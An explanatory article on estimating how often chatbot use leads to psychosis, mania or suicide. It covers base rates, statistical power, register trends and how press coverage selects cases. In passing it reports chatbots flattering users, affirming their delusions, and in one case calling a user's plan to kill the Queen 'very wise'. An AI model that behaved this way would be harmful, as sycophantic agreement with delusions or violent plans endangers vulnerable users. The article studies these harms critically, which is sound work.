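# Estimating how often chatbot use leads to psychosis and other rare psychological harms

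## What counts as a chatbot-linked breakdown, and as an excess

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are programs that answer written or spoken messages in conversational language. Each runs on a large language model, software trained on a vast body of text to predict the next word. Doctors, relatives and journalists have described users who, after days or months of intensive conversation, came to believe that the chatbot was conscious, that it loved them, or that together they had uncovered a hidden truth about the world. Some of these users went to hospital, and a few died or killed someone. Chatbot-linked psychosis, which the press calls "AI psychosis", means psychosis that began or worsened alongside chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused it.

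Many people become psychotic every year without using a chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots, so some users would become psychotic by coincidence. Case reports, however many, therefore cannot show whether chatbots have added to the total. The dispute is over excess cases, meaning those beyond the number that would have occurred without chatbots.

### The illnesses

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with reality, through delusions, hallucinations or disordered thinking. A hallucination is a perception with no outside source, such as a voice in an empty room. Disordered thinking shows in speech that shifts between topics until listeners cannot follow it. A delusion is a fixed false belief that persists despite contrary evidence, and it can occur without full psychosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) compares how the two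 main diagnostic manuals define a delusion. Both require the belief to be fixed, and the World Health Organization's manual also requires it to fall outside what the person's culture treats as normal.

Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, point out that diagnostic manuals list features of psychosis without defining it, and that the usual criteria for a delusion do not cleanly exclude superstition, religious experience or conspiracy theories. This is an old problem in psychiatry, but it affects estimates of chatbot-linked harm because two teams using different definitions will get different totals from the same users.

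Mania is a period of abnormally high or irritable mood, with racing thoughts, inflated confidence and little sleep. It occurs in bipolar disorder and can cause delusions, so a news story about a man who believes his invention will save the world may describe mania, another psychotic illness, or neither. A suicidal crisis can occur with or without mania or another psychotic illness.

First-episode psychosis is the first time a person becomes psychotic. Researchers usually date it by first contact with treatment, which tends to come late. That contact often follows weeks or months, sometimes years, of gradual changes such as bad sleep, withdrawal from friends, growing suspicion and a sense that ordinary things carry a private meaning. Clinicians call this early phase the prodrome. People often look for explanations as the illness develops. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based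 chatbots* notes that people in a first episode often put their early delusional perceptions to search engines, and that they can now use chatbots instead. An illness that began before someone used a chatbot can therefore be recorded as starting afterward.

### From a conjecture to a headline

In an August 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots could feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had tried ChatGPT and formed what he calls a gut feeling, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. As Dolan (2025) summarises the argument in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, talking to something that seems alive while knowing it is a machine produces a "cognitive dissonance" that could feed such delusions, especially if the chatbot confirms far-fetched ideas. Augustin, Pollak and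 Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, mention another part of the hypothesis, that few users understand how the technology works, which leaves room for paranoia. Østergaard had no verified cases at the time and illustrated the risk with imagined ones, such as a user convinced that a foreign intelligence agency was spying through the chatbot. The phrase "AI psychosis" does not reflect that his hypothesis concerned people already prone to psychosis.

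The editorial began to draw attention two years later. Dolan reports that its monthly views rose from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025, as news stories multiplied and critics attacked an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user. On 11 August the psychiatrist Keith Sakata wrote, in a post that Dazed reproduced, that he had seen 12 people hospitalised that year "after losing touch with reality because of AI". Later that month Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, helped put the phrase "AI psychosis" in the news. By September O'Toole (2025), in *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, was recording it for a linguists' mailing list as a recently coined term.

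Specialists objected almost at once to the word "psychosis". O'Toole's entry quotes James MacCabe of King's College London, who called it a misnomer and preferred "AI delusional disorder". Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist also at King's, said in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that the press cases his team had examined showed clear delusions but no hallucinations or disordered thought. This pattern led to the rival term "AI-associated delusions", which Augustin and colleagues use only for persistent false beliefs that a user builds up through sustained interaction with a chatbot.

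A second complaint is that a definition can be too broad. Nielsen and Osler single out a 2025 definition by Au Yeung's team, which covered the onset or worsening of any "adverse psychological/psychiatric symptoms" after intense or prolonged use. Someone with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps worse after long chats would qualify, even with no psychotic symptoms. In their 2026 paper, Au Yeung and colleagues limit the definition to psychotic symptoms. The earlier definition could easily produce a count many times higher.

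The third complaint is that "AI psychosis", and especially "AI-induced psychosis", assumes a cause that nobody has established. Nielsen and Osler compare it to speaking of "job loss psychosis". This is a persuasive argument against a new diagnosis, but it doesn't settle whether chatbots add cases. Losing a job could push some people into psychosis, and so add cases, without warranting its own diagnosis. Supporters of a distinct label have practical aims. Au Yeung and colleagues argue that with an agreed name, clinicians would remember to ask about chatbots and regulators could log harms as they log the side effects of medicines. Most of that requires a shared case definition, which could exist without a new disorder. Kumari and Otermans go further and write that chatbot psychosis is "no longer just a hypothesis". If they mean that people have become psychotic while immersed in chatbots, the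 case reports support them, but those reports don't establish an excess.

### Four different claims

"Chatbots cause psychosis" can mean at least four things, each with its own effect on the statistics.

| What chatbots might do | People who ever fall ill | First episodes per year | Relapses and severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make people ill who would have stayed well | More | More | More, as the new patients relapse |
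| Bring forward an illness that was coming anyway | Same | More at first, then back to the old level | More time spent ill |
| Worsen an existing illness | Same | Same | More |
| Supply the content of delusions | Same | Same | Same |

If chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, more people fall ill over their lifetimes. If chatbots only bring forward the onset in people who would have fallen ill anyway, the yearly count rises only temporarily. Suppose 1,000 people a year have a first episode, and chatbots start to bring the onset forward by six months for a tenth of them. In the first year 1,050 people fall ill, because 50 cases arrive early from the following year. After that the count returns to 1,000, since each year loses 50 cases to the year before and gains 50 from the year after. The patients are slightly younger, but no extra people have fallen ill.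 A researcher with data for only the first year would report 50 excess cases. Earlier onset is still a harm, because people lose months of health.

Worsening shows up elsewhere, in relapses, longer episodes and hospital admissions. A study restricted to first episodes would miss it entirely.

Technology has long supplied the content of delusions. Nielsen and Osler cite James Tilly Matthews, whose delusions, described in an 1810 account, involved a mechanical "air loom" that influenced him. Later patients had similar delusions about radio, television and satellites. Patients used the technology of their day to explain what was happening to them; it did not cause their illnesses. Morrin told Pharmaceutical Technology that earlier patients had delusions about technology, whereas people now have delusions "with" it, because the chatbot answers and elaborates. This is a plausible reason to expect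 chatbots to worsen delusions more than television could, but it is not yet evidence that they do.

Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous published a typology along similar lines in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, sorting cases by the role of the chatbot. Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, explains the four roles in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026):

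- Catalyst: the chatbot triggers psychotic symptoms in a person with no history of psychotic illness.
- Amplifier: it worsens the symptoms of someone with an existing illness. Torous imagines a patient who is managing well until a make-believe romance with a chatbot keeps them up all night and away from other people.
- Coauthor: user and chatbot develop a harmful story together, and the chatbot encourages risky acts. The example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had called his plan "very wise".
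- Object: the chatbot becomes what the delusion is about, as when a person who is developing schizophrenia decides that it has supernatural powers.

These roles match the four claims only loosely. The amplifier role corresponds to worsening, and the object role to content. The coauthor role describes how a delusion grows and what the person does about it, which matters a great deal for danger but little for the number of people ill. One patient's case can also involve several roles at once, which makes it hard to assign each record to a single category, as researchers in Tennessee did in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*.

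The catalyst role is the one that bears on excess cases, and the interview contains two versions of it. In one, the person has no previous history of psychotic illness, and in the other, the person "was not likely to develop the illness". Everyone in a first episode meets the first condition by definition, including people who would have developed schizophrenia without a chatbot. Only the second condition identifies people whom the chatbot made ill, and no medical record can confirm that a person meets it.

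### Vulnerability and stress

Psychiatrists commonly explain psychosis by a stress-vulnerability model. People differ in vulnerability because of genes, earlier illness or circumstances. Illness begins when this vulnerability and stresses such as sleep loss, isolation or drug use together pass a threshold, so the more vulnerable a person is, the less stress it takes. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) treats the chatbot as a new kind of stressor in this model. It could act directly, by endorsing odd beliefs, or indirectly, because people who talk to it late at night lose sleep and spend less time with others. Torous likewise told the Harvard Gazette that even where AI looks like the catalyst, the user has often been staying up all night and cutting off other people, which can bring on psychosis in somebody with a genetic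 predisposition.

People on both sides of the argument misuse this model. If illness depends on crossing a threshold, a family history of schizophrenia does not prove that the chatbot was irrelevant, as commentators sometimes assume. The person might have stayed well if either the inherited risk or the sleepless month of chatting had been absent. But a person close to the threshold might soon have fallen ill from some other stress, such as a bereavement, in which case the chatbot brought the illness forward. Press reports rarely include enough medical history to tell. Morrin's team concede that nobody can currently determine which of the people in the published stories already had risk factors (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025).

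### The counterfactual question, and the terms for counting

Interpreting a reported case, or a total of cases, requires asking whether each person would have become psychotic without the chatbot, and if so, when. Nobody can observe this for a single person. A chat log in which the chatbot affirms every delusion is good evidence of reinforcement, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the conversation. Researchers can estimate the answer for groups. They take the base rate, which is how often the condition occurs in a comparable population without the suspected cause, use it to calculate how many cases to expect, and subtract that from the number they observe.

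In an imaginary city of 100,000 adults, 60 have a first episode of psychosis over two years. Incidence is the rate of new cases, here 30 per 100,000 people per year. Epidemiologists calculate it by dividing new cases by person-years, the total time everyone was observed. Observing 100,000 people for two years gives 200,000 person-years, and a resident who moves away after six months contributes half of one. Prevalence is the share of people who have a condition at a given time or within a given period. If 400 residents are psychotic on 1 January, prevalence that day is 0.4 percent. This is higher than the yearly incidence because episodes last and recur, so researchers cannot tell how many people fell ill this year from a survey of who is unwell this week.

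The denominator is the group among whom the cases were counted. Ten alarming conversations in 10,000 is a rate of one in a thousand conversations, but if a single user wrote all ten, they represent only one person. Sakata's 12 patients have no stated denominator. Augustin and colleagues say that published cases cannot yield an incidence because nobody knows how many people use chatbots just as intensively and stay well.

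Ascertainment is the process of noticing and recording cases, and it is biased when some kinds of cases are more likely to be found than others. If every psychiatrist began asking new patients about chatbots, as Au Yeung and colleagues recommend, the number of recorded cases would jump even though the true number stayed the same.

Confounding occurs when a third factor drives both the exposure and the illness. Insomniacs have more hours at night to chat, and insomnia also raises the risk of psychosis, so heavy users could fall ill more often even if chatting had no effect. In reverse causation, the illness causes the heavy chatbot use. A man in the prodrome, the period of early symptoms before psychosis, may feel watched and question a chatbot about surveillance for months before he sees a doctor. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, consider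 it equally plausible that vulnerability leads to intensive use, which then makes the condition worse. Causation would then run in both directions, and a simple comparison of heavy and light users would overstate how much chatbot use contributed to the illness.

Relative risk is the ratio of two rates, and absolute risk is the chance of the outcome. If heavy use doubled the city's incidence from 30 to 60 per 100,000, the relative risk would be two, and the extra absolute risk would be 30 in 100,000, or about one person in 3,300 each year. Ten million heavy users would then have 3,000 excess cases a year, and even a 10% rise in incidence would mean 300.

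An excess of that smaller size would be very hard to see from a clinic. Torous told the Harvard Gazette that the news stories led him to expect a wave of patients, but it never came, and he is comfortable saying that AI is very rarely a catalyst. Nielsen and Osler similarly argue that if chatbots could really induce psychosis, so many people use them that there should have been noticeably more clinical incidents. Both points count against a large effect. But a service that treats an average of 100 first episodes a year will see about 80 to 120 in any given year by chance, so ten additional patients would be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

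## How many users would fall ill anyway

The number of chatbot users who would become psychotic this year regardless of chatbot use depends on the number of users and the incidence of first-episode psychosis in the general population. Companies occasionally publish user numbers. Estimates of incidence come from psychiatric epidemiology and vary greatly between groups and places.

### The incidence of first episodes

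In *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019) found 177 relevant publications and pooled 44 estimates of the incidence of all psychotic disorders among adults aged 18 to 64. This meta-analysis gave an average of 26.6 new cases per 100,000 person-years, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of averages compatible with the data) of 22.0 to 31.7. The figure covers non-affective psychosis (schizophrenia and similar illnesses) and affective psychosis (psychosis in bipolar disorder or severe depression). It excludes psychosis caused by drugs or physical disease.

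That interval describes uncertainty about the average, and the individual rates vary far more widely. They ranged from 6.3 per 100,000 in Santiago, Spain, to 90.0 in the United States. Jongsma and colleagues emphasize this variation and say they published averages partly to stop other people from improvising their own.

Age accounts for much of the variation in incidence. In a six-country study included in the meta-analysis, incidence was 44.2 per 100,000 at ages 18 to 24 and 5.5 at ages 60 to 64. Men fall ill 44% more often than women, although they are no more likely to develop affective psychosis. The gap between the sexes can be wide among the young. *A Bayesian Approach to Latent Class Modeling* describes a study of Montreal residents aged 14 to 25 that found 82.9 new cases of schizophrenia-type illness a year per 100,000 men and 32.2 per 100,000 women. The rate among ethnic minorities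 is 75% higher than among the majority. Rates also tend to be higher in cities and deprived areas.

Together, these influences produce large differences within one country. *Association of Environment With the Risk of Developing Psychotic Disorders* put incidence in rural East Anglia at 31.2 per 100,000 among people under 40, who have the highest risk. In *First-Episode Psychosis incidence pre-, during, and post-COVID-19 pandemic*, Quattrone, Petkari and colleagues (2025) found more than twice that rate, 68.4 per 100,000, in four boroughs of South London, even though they included all residents aged 18 to 64.

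Part of the variation comes from how researchers find cases. First-contact studies count people who reach a suitable psychiatric service, and researchers often confirm the diagnosis by interview or from case notes. Population registers collect diagnoses from an entire health system, and researchers usually accept these without checking them. For non-affective psychosis, Jongsma and colleagues calculated an average rate of 17.4 per 100,000 from first-contact studies and 90.9 from population registers. The register average is very imprecise, with an interval of 34.5 to 237.5, but registers also gave clearly higher rates for schizophrenia and for bipolar disorder with psychosis.

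The South London study shows how much the case definition matters. Quattrone's team screened 5,191 people referred to services for early psychosis and accepted 3,752 as first episodes. Counting every referral would have raised their rate by 38%. Their threshold was still fairly low, since one delusion or hallucination lasting a day was enough unless intoxication or a medical condition explained it. A chatbot user whose only symptoms were delusions would therefore count if they reached the service.

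Little of this evidence comes from poorer countries. Europe supplied 79% of the publications in the meta-analysis. *The incidence of non-affective psychotic disorders in low and middle-income countries* found four main publications with rates for all psychotic disorders, which ranged from 15.8 per 100,000 in São Paulo to 45.9 in Chengalpattu, India.

### Expected cases among users

At the pooled rate of 26.6 per 100,000 people a year, a group of 100 million users would have about 26,600 first episodes a year, or 510 a week, even if chatbots had no effect. ChatGPT alone had 700 million users in July 2025, according to *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. That many people would have about 186,000 first episodes a year, or almost 3,600 a week.

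Many of these people would have used the chatbot for homework or recipes, and nobody would connect it with their illness. But suppose one user in 100 talks to a chatbot for hours every day. Among 100 million users, that would be a million people, and 266 of them would have a first episode each year by coincidence, about five a week. Their chat logs could be full of delusions, and in some logs the chatbot would be agreeing with those delusions.

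Chatbot users are probably younger than the general population, which raises the expected number. In South London, 34% of first-episode patients were aged 18 to 24. That age group covers about 15% of the years from 18 to 64, so if residents were spread evenly across those ages, young adults would fall ill at about 2.3 times the average rate. If 30% of chatbot users were in that age group instead of 15%, the expected number per 100 million would rise by 22%, to about 32,500 a year. Where users live affects the number more than their age does. Even if every user were between 18 and 24, the rate from the six-country study would give 44,200 a year.

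| Rate applied to 100 million users | New cases per 100,000 a year | First episodes a year | First episodes a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santiago, Spain (lowest) | 6.3 | 6,300 | 120 |
| Pooled average | 26.6 | 26,600 | 510 |
| Pooled average, with twice the share of young adults | 32.5 | 32,500 | 620 |
| South London | 68.4 | 68,400 | 1,310 |
| United States (highest) | 90.0 | 90,000 | 1,720 |

The American figure calls for some caution, because the researchers took diagnoses from medical records and checked only some of them. But it may be more accurate for American users than an average dominated by small European studies. Jongsma and colleagues found that smaller studies tended to report lower rates.

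All these figures assume that users otherwise resemble the population, which may not be true. People with steady jobs could be more likely to use chatbots and less likely to become psychotic, whereas lonely or sleepless people might use chatbots more and already be at higher risk of psychosis. The figures also count only first episodes, while hospital doctors will also see relapses among users with an established illness.

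### Mania and suicide

No equally sound rate exists for mania. The nearest substitute is the incidence of bipolar disorder with psychosis. Jongsma and colleagues calculated this as 3.6 per 100,000 people a year from first-contact studies and 15.1 from population registers. Among 100 million users, that is 3,600 to 15,100 new cases a year, or roughly 70 to 290 a week. The psychosis total already includes these cases. They exclude mania without psychotic symptoms and later episodes in people already diagnosed, so the number of manic episodes among users must be considerably higher.

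The latest suicide estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) are for 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release. *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (International Association for Suicide Prevention, 2025) reports 727,000 deaths worldwide and an age-adjusted rate of 8.9 per 100,000. A separate modelling project, *Global, regional, and national burden of suicide, 1990–2021*, estimated 746,000 deaths and a rate of 9.0, so the global figure seems fairly secure. Regional rates ranged from 4.0 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa (UN News, 2025).

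At the global rate, 8,900 out of 100 million users would die by suicide each year, or about 170 a week. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* suggests that for each adult who dies by suicide, more than 20 others may attempt it. At that ratio, more than 178,000 of these users would attempt suicide each year.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a calculation of this kind in a September 2025 interview with Tucker Carlson. Fortune (2025) reported that he started from 15,000 suicides a week worldwide, supposed that 10% of those people used ChatGPT, and arrived at 1,500 a week. Both of his inputs are slightly high. The world has about 727,000 suicides a year, or 13,900 a week, and ChatGPT's 700 million users were closer to 9% of humanity. Multiplying 700 million by the WHO rate gives about 1,200 suicides a week.

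But that rate includes young children, who very rarely die by suicide and seldom have accounts. About three-quarters of the world's people are 15 or older. If all the users are in that group, they make up more than 11% of it, and the estimate rises to about 1,600 a week. Altman's 1,500 is therefore a reasonable expected number.

He went on to say of these users, "We probably didn't save their lives." The arithmetic cannot show whether ChatGPT saves lives or leads to deaths, because applying the world's suicide rate unchanged to its users means assuming that it neither causes nor prevents suicides. It is also unclear from the arithmetic how many of the 1,500 ever mentioned suicide to ChatGPT, and some may have used it only for work.

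### Trends that began before chatbots

Any estimate of excess cases depends on an accurate figure for how many cases would be expected that year without chatbots. Rates from earlier years may not provide that figure, because the incidence of psychosis was changing in several places long before ChatGPT was released.

In the largest recent study, Daniel Myran of North York General Hospital in Toronto and colleagues examined the records of 12,231,314 people in Ontario born between 1960 and 2009 (HealthDay, *Incidence of psychotic disorders higher in more recent birth cohorts*, 2026). Doctors had diagnosed a psychotic disorder in 152,587 of them, about one in 80. Between 1997 and 2023, the yearly incidence rose by 60% among people aged 14 to 20 but was stable or fell among those aged 21 to 50.

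Earlier diagnosis seems to explain only part of why incidence has risen among teenagers while staying flat or falling among adults. 2 Minute Medicine's *The incidence of psychotic disorders has increased in more recent birth cohorts* (2026) reports that 0.27% of people born in 1975 to 1979 had a diagnosis by age 20, compared with 0.55% of those born in 2000 to 2004. The share diagnosed by age 30 also rose, from 0.96% in the older group to 1.32% among those born in 1990 to 1994, which would not have happened if doctors were only diagnosing the same people earlier.

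Better access to assessment could still account for some of the rise. *Psychosis soars in younger generations* suggests that the study may also undercount older generations, because some people fell ill young and never returned to care. It lists drug use, economic stress and migration-related hardship among the possible causes of a real increase. Chatbots can't explain the trend, since ChatGPT was released only in November 2022.

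Trends differ in other places. In southeast London, *Change in incidence rates for psychosis in different ethnic groups* found that incidence rose from 49.4 to 63.1 per 100,000 over about a decade ending in 2012. In northern Finland, 1.01% of people born in 1966 had developed a psychosis by age 27, compared with 1.90% of those born in 1986. *A comparison of the cumulative incidence and early risk factors* attributes that increase to affective and other psychoses, not to schizophrenia.

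By contrast, *Estimations of incidences of mental disorders in statutory health insurance routine data* reports a clear fall in schizophrenia and related disorders in German health insurance records between 2006 and 2022, interrupted by a peak in 2014. The peak appeared because the insurers' data first included diagnoses from outpatient treatment in hospitals that year. A similar change in record-keeping in 2024 or 2025 could easily be mistaken for an effect of chatbots.

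### What a population register could detect

Suppose a country of one million people keeps a complete register of first episodes, and its true incidence stays at exactly 26.6 per 100,000 a year. The register will record 266 new cases in an average year. Independent events like these vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about the square root of the expected number, which here is about 16. In 95 years out of 100, the total will fall between about 234 and 298.

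A survey of one blog's readers later suggested two yearly rates for chatbot-linked psychosis, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. In a register covering one million people, the lower rate would add ten cases a year, too few to detect, while the higher rate would add 100, which would be obvious within a year. A register of this size could therefore confirm or rule out only the higher estimate.

Statisticians usually want a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with only a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The observation needed is then approximately

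N = 7.85 × b / d²

where N is in millions of person-years, b is the expected number of cases per million, d is the excess per million, and 7.85 comes from the two chosen probabilities. For b = 266 and d = 10, N is about 21 million person-years. A country of seven million people would need three years.

| Observation, in person-years | Expected first episodes | Chance variation, either way | Smallest excess a study would reliably detect, per million |
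|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 266 | 32 | 46 |
| 6 million | 1,596 | 78 | 19 |
| 21 million | 5,586 | 146 | 10 |
| 100 million | 26,600 | 320 | 4.6 |

These numbers assume that researchers know the baseline exactly. If they have to estimate it from a comparison group of the same size, they need about 42 million person-years in each group. Suicide is rarer, so the same absolute excess is easier to detect. Detecting ten extra deaths per million a year, on top of an expected 89, would take about seven million person-years.

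The calculation also spreads any excess over everyone, including people who never use a chatbot. Suppose 10% of a population uses chatbots heavily and this doubles their risk. The excess is then about 27 cases per million residents, and detecting it would take three million person-years of data. If only 1% are heavy users, the same doubling adds fewer than three cases per million. Detecting that would take almost 300 million person-years, which is nearly a year of complete records for the whole United States. A national total can therefore look normal even when a small group faces a serious danger. To find that danger, researchers need to know who the heavy users are, which ordinary health registers do not record.

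An existing upward trend can also be mistaken for an effect of chatbots, and studying a larger population doesn't solve this. The Ontario rate among people aged 14 to 20 rose by about 1.8% a year. Two more years of that trend would raise the rate by about 3.6%, almost as much as 10 extra cases on a base of 266 (3.8%). A comparison of 2025 with 2023 that assumed a flat baseline would therefore show an excess even if chatbots had no effect.

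Researchers can extend the earlier trend and look for a departure from it, but the answer depends on how they extend it. Adults over 20 may offer a cleaner test, because their incidence in Ontario was level or falling. They are also a relevant group, since the median age was 35 in the 185 accounts that *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected from users and people close to them. The volunteers who sent in accounts may not be typical, but the median gives no reason to restrict the search to teenagers.

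### Records since 2022

The South London study is the most informative one that extends past ChatGPT's release. There were 537, 655, 709, 705, 611 and 535 first episodes in the study years 2018/19 to 2023/24, which run from March to February. The total rose around the pandemic and then fell back. In 2023/24, the first full study year after the release, incidence was the same as in 2018/19, with a confidence interval from 11% below to 12% above.

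This is evidence against a large early effect. An excess of 100 cases per million would have added about 91 patients in these boroughs, a 17% rise, which is outside the interval. An excess of 10 per million would have added nine, too few to detect. This reasoning also assumes that incidence would otherwise have returned to its 2018/19 level. If it would have fallen below that level, the flat result could hide some additional cases.

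The same figures vary more than the square-root rule predicts. Quattrone and colleagues attribute the rise to the pandemic, but 118 of the additional cases appeared in the year ending in February 2020, before Britain's first lockdown. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 68 between two such years. The team also divided each year's cases by the same population figure, from the 2021 census, so people moving into or out of London could account for some of the changes. A 22% rise in one year, for reasons that remain unclear, would hide any plausible early signal from chatbots.

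The London data end in February 2024, the Ontario data in 2023 and the German data in 2022, all probably too early to capture the kind of chatbot use that worries psychiatrists. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), an analysis of posts on a large online forum, found that discussion of emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and of using it for mental health support, began to rise in May 2024, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4o.

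*Statistical Learning of Pediatric Mental Health-Related Emergency Department Visits* (2026) tracks visits by people under 18 in the Canadian province of Alberta through fiscal year 2025. There were about 10,130 mental health visits a year before the pandemic, 11,702 a year during it and 12,108 a year afterwards. That is an increase of about 20% from the first period to the last, but visits were already rising before the pandemic, and the totals aren't adjusted for population growth. The totals also combine all mental health problems, so if psychosis accounts for only a small share of visits, it could have doubled among these patients without much effect on the total.

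As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare the incidence of psychosis over time with chatbot use. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a search of medical records in Tennessee, comes closest. It reports a high number of chatbot-linked cases after the release of GPT-4o. It counts cases in which staff mentioned a chatbot in the notes, so the number also depends on how often doctors ask about chatbots.

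### Why a signal would arrive late

Like most researchers, Quattrone and colleagues dated each case by first contact with a service, and included people whose symptoms were "long-standing". A man who became delusional in January 2024 but first saw a psychiatrist that July would be missing from their final year. Some people never reach a service. Among the 84 accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* that gave a duration, symptoms had lasted a median of four months, and nine months or more in a quarter of the accounts.

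If chatbots began to cause 10% more first episodes on 1 June 2024, and every patient waited exactly six months before seeing a doctor, the number of new patients would not change until December. Over the first 12 months the register would show a 5% rise, half the true effect. It would not show the full 10% until the following year. Some patients wait much longer than six months, which would spread the increase over several years and make it look like a gradual trend.

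A change in the delay between falling ill and seeking help can also be mistaken for a change in how many people fall ill. If a service normally sees 1,000 new patients a year, and alarming news stories lead families to seek help one month sooner, about 83 patients will arrive this year instead of next. This year's total will rise by 8% and next year's will return to normal, even though the number of people falling ill hasn't changed.

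Publication adds further delay. The South London results appeared 13 months after the last case, and the Ontario results appeared more than two years after the end of 2023. At that pace, incidence figures for 2025, the first full calendar year after GPT-4o's release, would be published between early 2027 and early 2028.

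## News stories and surveys of clinicians

News reports appear much sooner than data from population registers. By the summer of 2025, journalists had described users who thought they were living in a simulation, had a divine mission or had awakened a conscious machine. These stories established that such breakdowns happen. Estimating how often they happen also requires knowing what share of cases reaches the news and how many such stories would appear even if chatbots were harmless.

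### The New York Times inquiry

In January 2026 The New York Times published an investigation by Jennifer Valentino-DeVries and Kashmir Hill, who had asked clinicians about their patients' use of chatbots. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists replied, and more than 30 described emergencies such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, a summary in the trade publication Becker's Behavioral Health, describes the experiences as overwhelmingly negative, although some clinicians had patients who used chatbots to practise skills or as a non-judgmental sounding board.

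Two of the accounts include numbers. In one year, a forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies and found that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of them before the crimes. A psychologist in Nashville saw seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated after sustained conversations with chatbots. Some of the seven had no previous mental illness.

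Two out of 30 is 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 22%. This rate comes from people who faced violent felony charges and saw a forensic psychiatrist. Psychosis is common in that group anyway, so the rate cannot be applied to chatbot users in general. No rate can be calculated for the seven patients because the size of the group they came from is not stated.

The 30 emergencies among 100 replies do not give a rate either, because clinicians who had seen something alarming had more reason to answer. The American Psychological Association (APA) later sent a survey to more than 19,700 psychologists. If only one in 650 of them had seen such an emergency, that would be 30 clinicians from a single profession. A few dozen emergencies across a large country would leave most clinics with none, so the inquiry is compatible with the experience of John Torous, the Harvard psychiatrist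 who expected a wave of patients that never came.

Unlike reporters or relatives, clinicians have examined the patient and can ask about earlier illness, but they still have to judge what caused the breakdown. One patient in Becker's summary, a healthcare professional, became convinced after two nights of chatbot use that her dead brother was communicating with her through digital traces. She was also restless and taking medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Stimulant medication and lost sleep can both contribute to psychosis, so her psychiatrist could not know whether the breakdown would have happened without the chatbot.

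### From illness to headline

The public hears of a breakdown only if someone recognises the illness and connects it with a chatbot. The patient or a relative must also be willing to talk, a chat log usually has to survive, and an editor has to want the story.

Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation for the British newspaper The Observer, shows how easily clinicians can overlook a patient's chatbot use. Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker, spent hours a day talking to xAI's chatbot Grok. He stopped sleeping and thought he was having a fatal brain haemorrhage. His family called paramedics and took him to several emergency departments, which sent him home each time. The family encouraged him to use his laptop because nothing else kept him still. In April 2025 he entered a psychiatric hospital under the Mental Health Act, and staff there took months to connect his illness with the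 chatbot.

After he recovered, Jim happened to see a news article about a support group for people with similar experiences, and he contacted its founder. He told his mental health worker what he had learned, and the worker agreed that his episode fitted the pattern. Without that article, his illness might never have been recognized as a chatbot case.

The number of published cases can be written as

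published cases = N × r × a × w × c × e

where N is the number of people who fall ill, r the chance that someone recognises the illness, a the chance that someone attributes it to the chatbot, w the chance that a witness is willing to speak, c the chance that a chat log survives, and e the chance that an editor runs the story. Each chance applies only to cases that have passed the steps before it.

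Nobody has measured these chances, so the table uses invented values for them. It starts from the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported for ChatGPT in October 2025. At the average incidence of 26.6 per 100,000, about 212,800 of them would have a first episode of psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

| Step | Chance of passing | Cases left per year |
|---|---|---|
| First episodes expected anyway | – | 212,800 |
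| Someone recognises the illness | 1 in 2 | 106,400 |
| Someone attributes it to the chatbot | 1 in 10 | 10,640 |
| A witness is willing to speak | 1 in 5 | 2,128 |
| A chat log survives | 1 in 2 | 1,064 |
| An editor runs the story | 1 in 5 | 213 |

Overall, one case in 1,000 becomes a news story. The press would publish about 213 stories a year, or four a week, even if chatbot use caused none of the cases.

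One in 1,000 may be too high an estimate of the share of coincidental cases that reach the press, because reporters would not cover a man who had only asked ChatGPT for recipes before he fell ill. If only the heaviest 1% of users could make the news, the same incidence gives about 2,130 coincidental first episodes a year, and the press would have to report one in ten to produce 213 stories, which seems high. But the best-known early collection of press cases, by Hamilton Morrin's team at King's College London, had only 17. Coincidence could produce that many in a year if the press reported one in 125.

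The formula cannot be used to estimate the number of patients from the number of stories. If each of the five chances could be half or double its value in the table, the same 212,800 illnesses could produce anywhere from seven to about 6,800 stories.

### Which cases get through

Selection by the press changes the mix of published cases as well as their number. Suppose 1,000 people have a chatbot-linked breakdown and 20 of them die. If half of the deaths reach the press but only 1% of the other cases do, readers will see ten deaths and about ten survivors. About half of the published cases are then fatal, compared with 2% of all cases.

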